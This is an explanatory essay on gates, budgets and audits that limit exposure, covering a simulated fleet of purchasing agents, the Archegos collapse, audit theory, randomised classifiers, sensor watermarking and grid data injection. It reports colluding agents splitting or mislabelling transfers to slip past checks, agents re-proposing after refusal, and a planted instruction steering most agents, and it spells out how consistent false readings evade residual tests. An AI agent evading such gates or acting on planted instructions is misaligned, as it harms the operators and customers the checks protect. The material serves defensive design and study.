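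In a separate trial, three language models worked on a live database under this scheme. With the small budget, the program prevented the loss in all 30 runs. After a first refusal, the models submitted an average of 1.0 to 2.4 more priced proposals, depending on the model and the task. Nobody told them to get around the gate, so its owner should expect follow-up requests even from honest agents.

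### A shared budget for fifty agents

Adding up exposure for each customer or agent can still miss the total for a whole fleet. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a company with 50 purchasing agents, each responsible for one product line. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it orders. The company tolerates $250,000 of exposure in one trading day. On a normal day, the agents buy independently and stay within this amount. Then an alert about rising prices makes it sensible for every agent to buy at once.

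The simulated day has 1,000 time steps. In each step an agent proposes a purchase with probability 0.0005, which rises to 0.05 for 50 steps after the alert. That comes to about 24 proposals in the calm period and 125 in the burst. A typical purchase is worth $15,000. The company later recovers an average of 75% of the money by cancelling or reselling, so an average purchase costs a quarter of its value.

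Mohammadi ran this 300 times with checks on individual orders only. The checks approved every purchase, no agent gave false information, and no order broke a rule, but the company's exposure exceeded its tolerance in every run and averaged 2.4 times the tolerance. With 20 times as many agents (1,000), exposure also grew 20-fold, to 48 times the tolerance. This larger figure adds little, because Mohammadi kept the tolerance at $250,000, and a real company with 1,000 purchasing agents would probably tolerate more.

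The proposed remedy is a shared ledger, which works as follows.

1. An agent proposes an action. A separate pricing service sets the charge c, and the agent has no say in it.
2. The program finds every account that the action counts against, namely the agent's own, that of the project it works on, and the company's.
3. For each account, it checks that reserved + committed + c ≤ B, where B is that account's budget. If any account fails this test, the program refuses the action.
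4. If all of them pass, it adds c to the reserved amount in every account.
5. When the action goes through, the reserved amount becomes committed. If the agent cancels, the program returns it.

Steps 3 and 4 run as one uninterruptible operation, so two agents can't both use the last of the budget. The charge is 52% of a purchase's value because only one purchase in twenty ends up costing more than that. The average cost is 25%, so a full ledger corresponds to a real exposure of about 0.48 times the tolerance. None of the 300 runs with the ledger exceeded the tolerance, so the true rate of exceeding it is below about 1.3% with 95% confidence.

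The ledger also performed better than the alternatives Mohammadi tried. One alternative was a circuit breaker that halts all agents once losses reach the tolerance. Losses reached 1.03 times the tolerance when the breaker received loss data instantly, and 2.2 times when the data arrived 50 steps late, because the agents had already spent the money by then.

In limiting exposure, the ledger also held back purchases the company may have wanted. It let through only 14% of the burst, although buying early was the sensible response to the alert. The burst used up the budget, so ordinary orders had to wait for the next window. When a human authority could approve a limited number of extra orders, ordinary purchasing recovered to 93%, but exposure rose by $75,000, which the ledger recorded as approved.

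In another test, colluding agents tried to move $1.5 million in transfers small enough to pass the individual checks. Without the ledger, all of it went through, and exposure rose to 3.9 times the tolerance. With the ledger, $459,000 went through however finely the agents split the money, because each dollar carries the same charge whatever the size of the transfer. Mohammadi counts this as a success because exposure stayed under the $250,000 tolerance. But the figures are consistent only if the company recovers three quarters of the stolen money, as it does with ordinary purchases, since the rise from 2.4 to 3.9 times the tolerance is $375,000, a quarter of $1.5 million. If the company recovered nothing, it would lose $459,000, or 1.8 times the tolerance.

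### Where the ledger fails

The ledger adds up charges correctly, but the charges themselves can be wrong. When Mohammadi let colluding agents declare final transfers as refundable, they moved $1.0 million and the company exceeded its tolerance in 77% of runs. The design tries to prevent this by taking each action's type from a trusted registry, which identifies the action by the tool and the address it calls. Unfamiliar actions are charged at the highest matching rate. The 77% figure therefore applies when the registry fails or someone corrupts it.

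With charges at half their proper value, the company exceeded its tolerance in 32% of runs. The normal charge is about twice the average loss, and halving it removes this cushion. A full ledger then corresponds to an exposure of about 0.96 times the tolerance, so ordinary variation can push losses past the tolerance. Doubling the budget has the same effect, and Mohammadi found that the company then exceeded its tolerance in 33% of runs. Overcharging is safer but blocks purchases. At four times the proper charge, the agents could carry out only 5% of the purchases they proposed, by value. Overcharging is also easier to notice because it causes refusals, whereas undercharging goes unnoticed until the losses arrive.

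The remaining failure involves no false statement. Mohammadi had the price alert also cut the share of money the company could recover from 75% to 25%, as might happen when everyone tries to cancel or resell at once. The company then exceeded its tolerance in 59% of runs while the ledger showed it within budget. A purchase in the burst now cost 75% of its value on average but carried a charge of 52%. On these averages, the company exceeds its tolerance once burst purchases fill a little more than half of the ledger. Raising the charge as soon as the burst begins would fix this, but noticing the burst five steps late still left 39% of runs over the tolerance, and noticing it ten steps late was no better than never noticing it.

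These results come from a simulation whose prices Mohammadi chose, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often real fleets would fail. Mohammadi also searched 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks for evidence that real agents act together. On one benchmark, agents given the same task tended to take the same consequential actions, which is expected, since agents asked to cancel a booking will tend to cancel it. More worryingly, when agents with different tasks all read the same planted instruction, an average of 84% took the same outside action, so an attacker could use a single document to set off a burst.

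A shared ledger also needs someone with the authority to keep it. One company can require all of its agents to use the same ledger, but competing lenders usually don't share their records. A client who borrows from several of them may be the only one who knows the total debt.

### Archegos

Archegos Capital Management, the private investment firm of former New York hedge fund manager Bill Hwang, collapsed in March 2021. Its lenders allegedly lost more than $10 billion, according to the Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC, CFTC and DOJ Charge Archegos and Principals*. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion of this. Its board commissioned an investigation, and the bank's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) gives an unusually detailed account of a limit that failed.

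Archegos mostly used total return swaps, in which the bank pays the client when a share rises and the client pays the bank when it falls. The client therefore gets the gains and losses without owning the share. The bank normally buys the share to protect itself and takes a deposit, called initial margin, in case the client can't pay. If the client defaults after the price falls, the bank has to sell the share at a loss, which the deposit may not cover.

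Swaps also made it easy to spread a position across lenders. Financial Advisor's *Archegos Founder Bill Hwang Hit With Criminal Charges* reports that, according to prosecutors, Hwang bought shares directly until he approached 5% of a company, the level that required disclosure, and then switched to swaps. Some of his positions came to more than half of a company's shares. The CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, counted at least eight lenders, each of which saw only a fraction of the total.

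Each lender therefore had to ask Archegos about the rest. The CFTC alleges in its complaint that the firm repeatedly misstated the size of its largest positions, its total exposure, its free cash and how fast it could sell. By March 2021 its largest position was about 70% of the fund's net assets, and the CFTC alleges that employees consistently gave lenders a false figure for it. A former risk manager at the Swiss bank UBS described the effect at Hwang's trial. According to the summary of his testimony in Caproasia's *Bill Hwang Family Office, Archegos Capital Management*, Archegos claimed to have 30 to 40% of its equity in free cash, and UBS increased its exposure from $8 billion to $10 billion in February 2021.

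Archegos gave Credit Suisse similar assurances, saying that the portfolio the bank could see was representative of the whole. In February 2021 it reported $6.6 billion in free cash and excess margin, but refused to answer specific questions about its holdings at other banks. It had already given the bank some cause for concern in December 2020, when it reported that its five largest holdings were worth 175% of its net assets.

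### What the bank's limits measured

Credit Suisse set limits on two measures of its exposure to Archegos, both computed from the positions on the bank's own books. Potential exposure was an estimate of the most the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted, after subtracting Archegos's deposit and ignoring the worst 5% of outcomes. Scenario exposure was the loss in a standard market crash, in which shares fall by 30% in developed markets and 45% in emerging markets and Japan. Until 2019 Archegos posted a deposit of about 20% of the value of its swaps and never broke the limit on potential exposure. That year the bank cut the rate to 7.5% at Archegos's request. The deposit was also fixed in dollars, so it covered a smaller share of the position as the shares rose. For example, a deposit of $7.5 million on a $100 million position covers only 3.75% of it once the shares have doubled.

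The limits then gave repeated warnings.

| Date | Reading | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Scenario exposure of $828 million | $250 million | From September, the bank used a milder crash scenario |
| August 2020 | Potential exposure of almost $530 million | $20 million | Staff doubted the new model behind the figure |
| January 2021 | Potential exposure of $46 million | $20 million | The bank raised the limit to $50 million |
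| February 2021 | Scenario exposure of about $1.4 billion | $500 million, after an increase | The bank asked for $750 million in margin and accepted $500 million |

The milder scenario, with falls of 20% and 30%, still put Archegos at nearly twice its limit. When the bank raised the limit to $50 million, it also downgraded Archegos's credit rating to a level at which its guidelines allowed $10 million. By late January, before a senior risk officer had approved the increase, the measured exposure had passed $700 million.

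In February, engineers at the bank calculated that its usual rules for shares bought on credit would require Archegos to post another $3 billion in margin. The head of the unit that managed client risk, a former salesman who had covered Archegos, asked for less strict rules. The resulting proposal required about $1.3 billion, and Archegos ignored it. Between 11 and 19 March the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion in gains on its swaps. The bank had no legal right to withhold this money, but it could have demanded more margin at three days' notice, and the investigators found no evidence that it considered this. On 24 March Archegos said it could not meet the next day's payments, and two days later the bank declared it in default.

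### Bad data and ignored data

Some of the bank's data were unreliable. The bank changed its model for potential exposure in January 2020, and the results were erratic. On 5 March 2021, three weeks before the default, the model estimated the potential exposure at about $220,000. A strict gate using only this number would have approved new trades that day. The bank's risk committees also worked with figures that were four to six weeks old.

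The scenario limit had a different weakness. It assumed that all shares fall together. Suppose a fund holds $10 billion of one company's shares and has bet $9 billion against the market. If every share falls by 20%, the fund loses $2 billion on the company and gains $1.8 billion on the bet, for a net loss of $200 million. If the company's shares fall by half and the rest of the market doesn't move, it loses $5 billion. At Credit Suisse's request, Archegos added more than $1 billion of such bets against the market. They lowered its scenario exposure but barely protected the bank against a fall in ViacomCBS, Archegos's largest holding. The CFTC alleges that these bets were critical in persuading lenders to let Archegos keep buying.

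Even so, the investigators put most of the blame on the bank's failure to act on what it knew. Even under the milder scenario, the scenario exposure was over its limit in almost every week from July 2020 until the default. The bank calculated this figure from its own records, without relying on anything Archegos said. Archegos's claims about cash and its record of paying on time affected the later decision about whether to enforce the limit, because they gave people reasons to wait. Two of the bank's analysts had even guessed the hidden part, and in February both warned that other banks probably held the same positions and might all try to sell at once.

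An automatic gate that enforced the original scenario limit would have refused most new bets on rising shares from the summer of 2020, and no one could have negotiated an exception. But much of the later growth in Archegos's positions came from rising share prices, which a check on new trades doesn't affect. The bank also changed the scenario and raised both limits, and a deterministic gate would have enforced the new settings just as strictly. Archegos could also have taken its trades to another lender. A limit based on its total positions would have stopped it much earlier, but no lender knew the total until the evening before the default, when Archegos told its lenders that it had $120 billion in positions and $9 to 10 billion in equity.

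US authorities brought criminal and civil cases in April 2022. In its *Complaint* (2022), the SEC, the US securities regulator, accused Hwang, three employees and the firm of deceiving lenders and of trading to push up share prices. Two of the employees pleaded guilty to related crimes, according to FX News Group's *SEC amends complaint against Archegos, Bill Hwang*. In July 2024 a Manhattan jury convicted Hwang and the third employee, chief financial officer Patrick Halligan. The judge sentenced Hwang to 18 years in prison that November, and Hwang appealed. In the SEC's civil case, another judge refused to dismiss the claims against Hwang but dismissed some of those against Halligan, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Archegos Founder Hwang Must Face SEC Fraud Charges*.

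### Banks reporting on themselves

The misreport can also come from inside the institution that the limit protects. Credit Suisse rated its hedge fund clients with a scoring model. In the review of Archegos for 2020, the model calculated correctly from the leverage and transparency inputs, but the analyst had entered leverage (the fund's positions divided by its own capital) as four to five times when the actual figure was six. The analyst argued that the fund's bets against the market made six too harsh. Entering six would have lowered the rating by another notch. The analyst also gave Archegos a better transparency score than before, although the investigators saw no change in how much it disclosed.

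Banks also have a financial reason to understate risk to their regulators. Under the Basel rules, the international standards for bank capital, a bank could use its own estimate of trading risk to calculate how much capital it needed. The usual estimate, value-at-risk, is a daily loss that the bank expects to exceed on only one day in a hundred. Outsiders can test it by counting the days with larger losses. Over a year of 250 trading days, losses should exceed an accurate figure two or three times.

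*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) used this test and found that banks' losses exceeded their reported risk significantly more often in the quarter after their equity capital fell. The effect was stronger at banks with large trading businesses and during stress across the financial system. This fits deliberate understatement, since a bank short of capital gains most from a low estimate. But market turbulence could also explain the pattern, because it can reduce a bank's capital and also makes honestly built models fail more often. To separate the two explanations, the paper used a step in the Basel rules where the benefit of underreporting changes abruptly, and the results again pointed to the incentive to save capital.

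## Audits, penalties and randomised checks

A lender who cannot see a client's other positions can still demand proof of them from time to time, and punish the client if the proof contradicts the report. Suppose a false report gains the client g if nobody detects it and costs F if somebody does, and audits catch a lie with probability p. An honest report brings neither gain nor loss. Lying brings (1 − p)g − pF on average, so it does not pay when

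p ≥ g/(g + F).

If a liar gains $1 million when undetected and loses $4 million when caught, audits have to catch at least 20% of lies to make lying unprofitable. On average, a liar gains $50,000 at 19% and loses $50,000 at 21%. This percentage is p, the chance of catching a lie, which can be lower than the chance of an audit. If auditors overlook half of the lies they examine, the lender has to audit at least 40% of reports.

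If a gate only refuses the request when it detects a lie, it imposes no penalty. F is then zero, and the condition holds only if the gate catches every lie.

Raising F to $99 million would cut the necessary p to 1%, which would save money on audits. But audits sometimes accuse honest people, who then face the same penalty. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) show in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, whereas a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more checks. In their model, the best audit intensity is the lowest one that deters faking.

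In the paper's example, a lender scores applicants on income, a credential and self-reported assets, and a rejected applicant needs one more point. Acceptance is worth 1 to the applicant, minus 0.6 for earning the credential, 0.3 for faking income or 0.2 for faking assets. Being caught faking replaces the 1 with −1, a loss of 2. If audits catch 5% of fakes, faking assets subtracts 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so the applicant fakes them. If audits catch 40%, it subtracts 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential instead.

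Audit rates of 20% on assets and 15% on income would have been enough. If the applicant had no affordable honest way to qualify, the rate on assets would have to be 40%, because he would have more to gain from faking. Giving people an honest way to qualify can therefore substantially reduce the auditing needed.

### Auditing only above a threshold

Suppose a company checks the receipts for every expense claim above $500 and none below, and its employees know this. For a claim of $499, the probability of a check, p, is zero, so an employee gains by lying, however large the penalty. The threshold limits the size of each lie, but an employee who might have invented a $2,000 dinner now invents one for $499, or four of them.

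This problem is worse for exposure reports, because a client who lies wants to report a low number. A bank that investigates only clients who report more than 80 will spend its time on honest clients whose exposure is 85, while a client whose exposure is 120 reports 79 and escapes investigation.

Brzustowski and Erlanson's *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (2024) studies how to divide a good among people who all want more of it when only some of them can be audited. In the best scheme, everyone who reports a need below a cutoff gets the same basic amount without an audit. Those who report a need above the cutoff enter a pool for random audits, and anyone caught lying gets nothing. The company could do something similar by paying a flat allowance without receipts and checking a random share of the larger claims. Since every small claim would bring the same payment, nobody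 would gain by moving a claim to $499.

### Costly state verification

Townsend (1979) derived the principle behind such flat payments in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*. In his model, an entrepreneur sees how much a project earned, but an investor can find out only through a costly audit. They agree in advance which results will lead to an audit and how much the entrepreneur will pay for each result. Both know how likely each result is, and audits are always accurate.

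When the contract requires no audit, the payment must be constant, because otherwise the entrepreneur would always claim the unaudited result with the lowest payment. When there is an audit, the payment plus the audit cost must be below this constant, or the entrepreneur would never ask for one. Townsend showed that, under some further assumptions about costs and attitudes to risk, the best contract requires audits only for results below a cutoff. This resembles ordinary debt, in which the entrepreneur pays a fixed sum in good times, and in bad times declares bankruptcy, opens the books and pays less.

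The contract requires audits of bad results because a liar would want to claim them. By the same logic, an exposure gate should audit reassuring reports, but most reports are reassuring, so auditing them all would be expensive.

Random audits reduce the expense. Suppose a project earns either 100 or 60, and the entrepreneur owes 60 after a good year and 40 after a bad one. Townsend's basic scheme audits every claim of a bad year. An entrepreneur who lies about a good year saves 20 if nobody checks (g = 20). If caught, he can lose all 100, which is 40 more than he owed (F = 40). Auditing a third of bad-year claims is therefore enough to remove the incentive to lie. Townsend proved that random audits can beat his deterministic scheme and called this a "major criticism" of it.

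In 1989 the economists Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed that random audits are optimal under very general conditions, and that the auditor should also reward people found honest in an audit. In the example, the investor could charge 50 if a claimed bad year isn't audited, and nothing if an audit confirms the claim. If the investor audits 20% of claims, an honest entrepreneur still pays 40 on average. A liar who isn't audited now saves only 10, so auditing 20% of claims is enough to deter lying, where a third was necessary before. Liars never receive the reward, so it makes only honesty more attractive. But it also makes an honest entrepreneur's payment uncertain, and one who dislikes risk would want a smaller reward.

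Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025) find in *Tight Samurai Accountant* that a deterministic audit policy can be efficient only when the payment works like debt, so that the payer hands over everything up to a fixed amount and keeps the rest. The efficient policy then audits every payment below that amount and none above. All other efficient policies in their model use random audits. A policy is efficient if any change that collects more from someone, or audits someone less often, also collects less from someone or audits someone more often. The model assumes that the payer can lose everything he holds but no more, and that he cares only about his average outcome.

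These results all assume that the auditor keeps to the announced policy. If the policy works, everyone reports honestly, and each audit costs money and finds nothing. *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017) points out that the auditor may then prefer to skip the audits, and that outsiders find it very hard to check whether someone is following a random policy.

Software could make the selection of audits easier to check. A gate could select audits using a secret random seed, publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the seed beforehand, and reveal the seed at the end of the month. Anyone could then rerun the selection and confirm that the gate had requested the right audits. The gate is still deterministic, since the seed is part of its internal state, but clients cannot predict which reports it will select.

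### Strategic classification

When audits are unavailable, the owner of a rule can still account for how people will respond to it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a two-player game between Jury and Contestant.

1. Jury publishes a rule f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each set of features.
2. Contestant has true features x and sees the rule. He can change his features to y at a cost c(x, y), which both players know.
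3. Jury applies f to the changed features and wins if the result is right for the original ones.

Contestant gains 2 from being accepted rather than rejected. If the rule already accepts him, he does nothing. Otherwise he finds the y with the lowest cost to reach among those the rule accepts, and moves there if that cost is below 2.

In one example, a school admits children partly by the number of books at home, which predicts success at school but is easy to change. The school wants to admit children from homes with more than 100 books. If each extra book costs 0.1, a family will buy up to 19 books to get in. With the bar at 101, families with as few as 82 books will buy enough to reach it. With the bar at 120, only families that already had more than 100 books will do so, and the school admits exactly the children it wanted.

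If the school doesn't know the ideal cutoff, it can estimate one from data on past pupils. The algorithm by Hardt and colleagues tries a series of thresholds, calculates who would change their features to reach each one, and keeps the threshold with the fewest errors. With enough examples, it gets arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy. This guarantee requires a "separable" cost, which roughly means that each set of features has a value and the cost of changing from one set to another is the difference between their values. In tests on spam from a Brazilian social network, the method beat a standard classifier even when the assumed costs were somewhat wrong.

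The adjusted threshold resembles the margin for random error, except that its size depends on how much people can afford to change their inputs. It also disadvantages people who don't manipulate them. A family with 110 books deserves a place but has to buy ten more to get it, and if it refuses, it loses the place to families that do buy extra books. Similarly, a lender that lowered its exposure limit by 20 because clients typically hide 20 would penalise clients who report honestly. The method fails when a false report is as easy to make as a true one. A client whose true figure is 50 can simply type 20, so no threshold on that number can separate safe clients from unsafe ones.

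Computation also limits the method. Hardt and colleagues proved that for general costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, if a widely held conjecture about computation is true, no efficient algorithm can find even a local optimum, which is a rule that small changes don't improve.

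Ebrahimi and Franceschetti object that in most of this literature the owner can change only the rule, and so can respond to a fakeable feature only by giving it less weight or dropping it. Either response hurts honest applicants, because the feature carried real information about them. With audits, the owner can keep the feature and make faking it unprofitable. But deciding what to audit is also NP-hard when people can fake through overlapping sets of features and the owner has a fixed number of inspections. The problem becomes tractable if the owner instead pays a price for each inspection.

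### When determinism helps an attacker

Someone with a copy of a deterministic gate can privately try a million inputs and submit only one that passes. The gate's log then contains only one ordinary request. Keeping the rule secret makes this harder, but Hardt and colleagues warn against relying on secrecy, since rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from past decisions. A random choice made after the attacker has committed to an input can't leak in advance.

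Suppose a company has two programs that judge whether a scanned invoice is genuine. A forger can alter his invoice so that program A accepts it, or so that program B does, but no single alteration gets past both. If the company always uses A, the forger always succeeds. If it flips a coin to choose the program for each invoice, he has to guess which one, and his success rate falls to 50%.

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) compares this situation to matching pennies and derives exactly how much a coin flip between programs helps. For each case, it takes the share of programs an attacker could fool one at a time and subtracts the largest share he could fool with a single alteration. For the forged invoice, this gap is 1 − ½ = ½. Under attack, the random mixture's error rate is the average error rate of its members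 minus the average gap. A mixture therefore beats the best single program only if the average gap is large enough to make up for including worse programs. In one example, every straight-line classifier has an error rate of at least one third under attack, but a coin flip between two of them lowers it to a quarter.

The company would do better to run both programs and pay only if both accept, because the forger would then never succeed. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that for any randomised classifier with two possible answers, some deterministic one does at least as well under attack. A randomised classifier accepts each input with probability h, and a deterministic version accepts whenever h exceeds a fixed cutoff. The average error rate of these versions, over all cutoffs from 0 to 1, is no higher than the randomised classifier's, so at least one version must do at least as well. For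 the two invoice programs, a cutoff below ½ means accepting when either program accepts, and a higher one means accepting only when both do.

The theorem has conditions, and the deterministic version may be more complicated than the classifiers it comes from. For example, combining two classifiers with straight boundaries can produce one with a bent boundary. The deterministic version may also cost more to run, because the company has to run both programs on every invoice. Requiring invoices to pass both programs also increases wrongful refusals. If each program independently rejects 3% of genuine invoices, the pair rejects about 6%.

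The theorem also fails when there are more than two possible answers. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, constructed cases with several classes where randomising significantly lowers the best achievable error rate. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a gate that can approve a request, refuse it or send it to a human.

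Earlier claims for randomisation were stronger. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, argued that a randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one, and reported 55% accuracy under attack on a standard image test, compared with 42% for a common deterministic defence. Their proof assumed an attacker with an extra penalty on his choices, which the 2023 theorem does not. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, later research also found that existing methods for building such random mixtures were more vulnerable than their inventors had claimed. Another common defence adds random noise to each input, and *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general way to make such classifiers deterministic without losing their performance. (Randomised smoothing, a related method, takes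 a vote over many noisy copies of the input.)

A forger can beat a coin flip by retrying, just as they can beat a gate with noisy readings. A forger who can resubmit the same invoice ten times, with a new coin flip each time, has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once.

The case for randomness is much stronger for audits than for classifiers. An auditor picks reports at random because checking all of them costs too much. A company that can afford to run every classifier on every invoice has no such reason to pick one at random.

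### Exposing replayed sensor data

Random signals are also useful when an attacker controls the sensor data. In a replay attack, the attacker records a plant's readings during normal operation and later feeds them back to the controller while interfering with the plant. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) describes an attacker who also sends malicious commands during the replay. The recorded readings are real and have the right amount of noise, so a check for implausible values does not detect the attack.

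In 2009 Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a countermeasure now called physical watermarking. The controller adds a small, secret random signal to its commands and checks whether the plant's response to that signal appears in the readings. The controller can detect a replayed recording because it contains only the response to an old signal.

For example, suppose a controller raises or lowers a pump's setting by 1 unit at random every second, and the flow responds by half a unit in the same direction. The flow meter has random error with a standard deviation of 1, so a single reading is weak evidence of whether the data is live. The controller multiplies each change in the setting (+1 or −1) by the flow's deviation from its normal level and averages the products. The average is close to 0.5 with live data and close to 0 with a recording. If the controller raises an alarm whenever the average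 over 100 seconds is below 0.25, it gives a false alarm in about 0.6% of 100-second periods with live data and misses about 1.3% of replays.

The added signal keeps the pump from running quite steadily. Halving the signal would disturb the flow less, but the controller would then need about 400 seconds to detect an attack with similar reliability, and the attacker could do damage in the meantime. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, calculate the best compromise between control performance and detection. *Co-Design of Watermarking* proposes designing the controller and the signal together to reduce the loss of control performance, instead of adding a signal to a finished controller.

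The controller also needs a model of how the plant should respond. Liu and colleagues developed a method that learns this model during operation, and proved that it converges to the optimal signal, but only for linear systems whose behaviour doesn't change over time. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) extends the technique to processes that change continuously under a digital controller, and includes a quadrotor drone among its examples.

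A more capable attacker can defeat the watermark. If he can read the commands as the controller sends them and knows how the plant responds, he can calculate the expected response and add it to his false readings. He can also subtract 10 from every live reading. The altered readings still contain the response to the secret signal, so they pass the test even though every value is wrong.

### Where penalties fail

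The audit condition depends on a penalty that the reporter will actually suffer. Someone with only $50,000 to lose can't pay a $4 million fine. If a lie gains him $1 million, audits have to catch more than 95% of lies for a fine alone to deter him. A firm close to collapse may have even less to lose. Archegos's lenders could have cut it off for lying, but they might also have done so if it had answered honestly. Prison can deter some people when fines can't, although Bill Hwang was sentenced more than three years after the banks lost their money.

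The authorities also have to find the liar. If an audit exposes a lie but identifies the person behind it only with probability q, the condition becomes

p ≥ g/(g + qF).

With the original figures and q = 10%, the necessary rate rises from 20% to 71%. Someone who can open a new customer account under a false name each time they are caught has a q close to zero. The firm can raise q by verifying identities, or raise F by taking a deposit before it accepts any reports.

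Some reporters don't respond to incentives. A software agent has no money, so a fine must fall on its operator, who may not know what the agent reported. A broken sensor, or an agent following instructions hidden in a document, will send false reports whatever the penalty. Audits that catch 20% of lies can stop every lie by a calculating client who faces the $4 million penalty, but they let through 80% of the false reports from these sources.

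## False data that passes consistency checks, and independent readings that catch it

Penalties can't deter a faulty sensor, but operators can catch false readings by checking whether measurements of the same system agree, as physics requires. If 5 amperes flow into a junction and two wires leave it, the currents in those wires must add up to 5 amperes. If the readings don't, at least one is wrong. Power-grid operators run such checks automatically. An attacker can pass them by falsifying several readings together so that they still agree, and a gate that uses those readings will then approve unsafe actions.

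### Estimating a state from readings

Operators can't measure every quantity they need, and every meter has some error. State estimation combines the available readings into a best guess about the whole system. Its simplest model is

z = Hx + e,

where x lists the n true values, z lists the m readings, and e lists the meters' errors. H is a matrix, a table of fixed numbers that converts any x into the readings that perfect meters would give.

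Suppose three meters measure x₁, x₂ and the difference x₁ − x₂, so the rows of H are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). Two readings are enough to work out both values, so the third is redundant and can be used to check the others.

Real readings never agree exactly. The estimator therefore looks for the values x̂ that best fit all of them. It takes the difference between each reading and its fitted value, squares it, divides by the variance of that meter's error so that accurate meters count for more, and minimises the total. The solution is

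x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz,

where W is a diagonal matrix that holds one over each meter's variance. For three equally accurate meters, this comes to

x̂₁ = (2z₁ + z₂ + z₃)/3 and x̂₂ = (z₁ + 2z₂ − z₃)/3.

The remaining differences, z − Hx̂, are the residual. The minimised total is the test statistic, and the operator raises an alarm when it is too large. If the readings are unmanipulated and their errors are Gaussian, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, here one. It then exceeds 6.63 only 1% of the time, according to LibreTexts' *Table of Chi-square critical values*.

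Suppose that x₁ is really 104 and x₂ is 100, that a gate refuses a certain action whenever x₁ is above 103, and that each meter's error has a standard deviation of 0.5. For simplicity, let the actual errors be zero, so the meters read 104, 100 and 4. An attacker lowers the first reading by 3, leaving readings of 101, 100 and 4. The estimates become 102 and 99, which imply readings of 102, 99 and 3, each 1 away from the reading received. The test statistic is (1 + 1 + 1)/0.25 = 12. This is above 6.63, so the alarm goes off and stops the gate from acting on the false estimate of 102.

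A smaller change can get through. If the attacker lowers the first reading by only 2, the estimate of x₁ falls to 102.7, which is still under the limit, and the statistic is 5.3, too low to trigger the alarm. The test has to tolerate ordinary noise, which leaves some room for an attacker who controls only one meter. When the meters' random errors are included again, the alarm catches a change of 3 about 81% of the time and a change of 2 about 39% of the time.

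An attacker who also controls a second meter no longer needs luck. Lowering the first and third readings by 3 each gives 101, 100 and 1. These readings are perfectly consistent, so the estimate of x₁ is 101 and the residual is zero.

### Why the residual doesn't change

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that this works in general. The attacker chooses the error c that the estimate should contain and adds a = Hc to the readings. Write K for (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW, so that x̂ = Kz. Multiplying K by H gives the identity matrix, so the new estimate is

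K(z + Hc) = x̂ + c,

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The two Hc terms cancel, so the residual is exactly what it was before the attack, including the meters' real noise. Any test based on the residual therefore gives the same result with or without the false data. In the example, c is (−3, 0) and Hc is (−3, 0, −3). Untampered meters would give the same false readings if the true state were different, so comparing the readings only with one another cannot reveal the attack.

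Liu and colleagues also proved that an attacker who controls m − n + 1 meters, one more than the number of redundant readings, can always hide some error in the estimate. In the example, that is two meters. The hidden error may still be useless to the attacker. Someone who controls only the second and third meters can falsify x₂ without being detected, but cannot lower x₁ that way.

In simulations of a grid with 300 buses (junctions where lines, generators or customers connect) and 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that an attacker needed to control 10 meters in most cases to put a chosen error into a chosen variable. At the weakest points of their test grids, four meters were enough to hide some error. An attacker who couldn't choose which meters to control needed far more. In the 300-bus grid, controlling a random 30% of the meters gave about a 60% chance of success.

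The attacker also needs to know H, which depends on how the grid is wired. Power companies usually keep the wiring secret, but Liu and colleagues point out that a commercial mapping service already covered every major substation and high-voltage line in North America.

Their proof uses a linear approximation of power flow, but the real equations are nonlinear. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, explain why the limit still holds for the real equations. The sets of readings that physics permits form a surface in the space of possible readings, and the test statistic measures the squared distance from the actual readings to that surface. An attacker who moves the readings along the surface doesn't change this distance, whether the surface is flat, as in the linear model, or curved, as in the full one.

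### An agent and a gate with one source of facts

Language models can now propose commands for a power grid. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a deterministic gate that simulates each command on a model of the grid and blocks it if, for example, a line would overload or part of the grid would be disconnected. In a simulated 14-bus grid, a random generator standing in for a manipulated language model made 421 unsafe proposals in 500 trials, and the gate released none of them.

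Rafy cautions that this zero only confirms that the program follows its own rule, because the same grid model and data determined which proposals counted as unsafe. Errors that nobody had chosen to mislead the gate still caused it to approve unsafe proposals. It approved 5.63% of them when the true loads differed from the measured ones by up to 20%, and 30.09% when the lines could carry 20% less than the records stated.

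Xia (2026) describes a "shared-evidence failure" in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*. An agent that plans an action and a gate that checks it usually read the same state estimate and records. If an attacker corrupts these, the agent proposes an unsafe action and the gate approves it, and their agreement adds no evidence that the action is safe.

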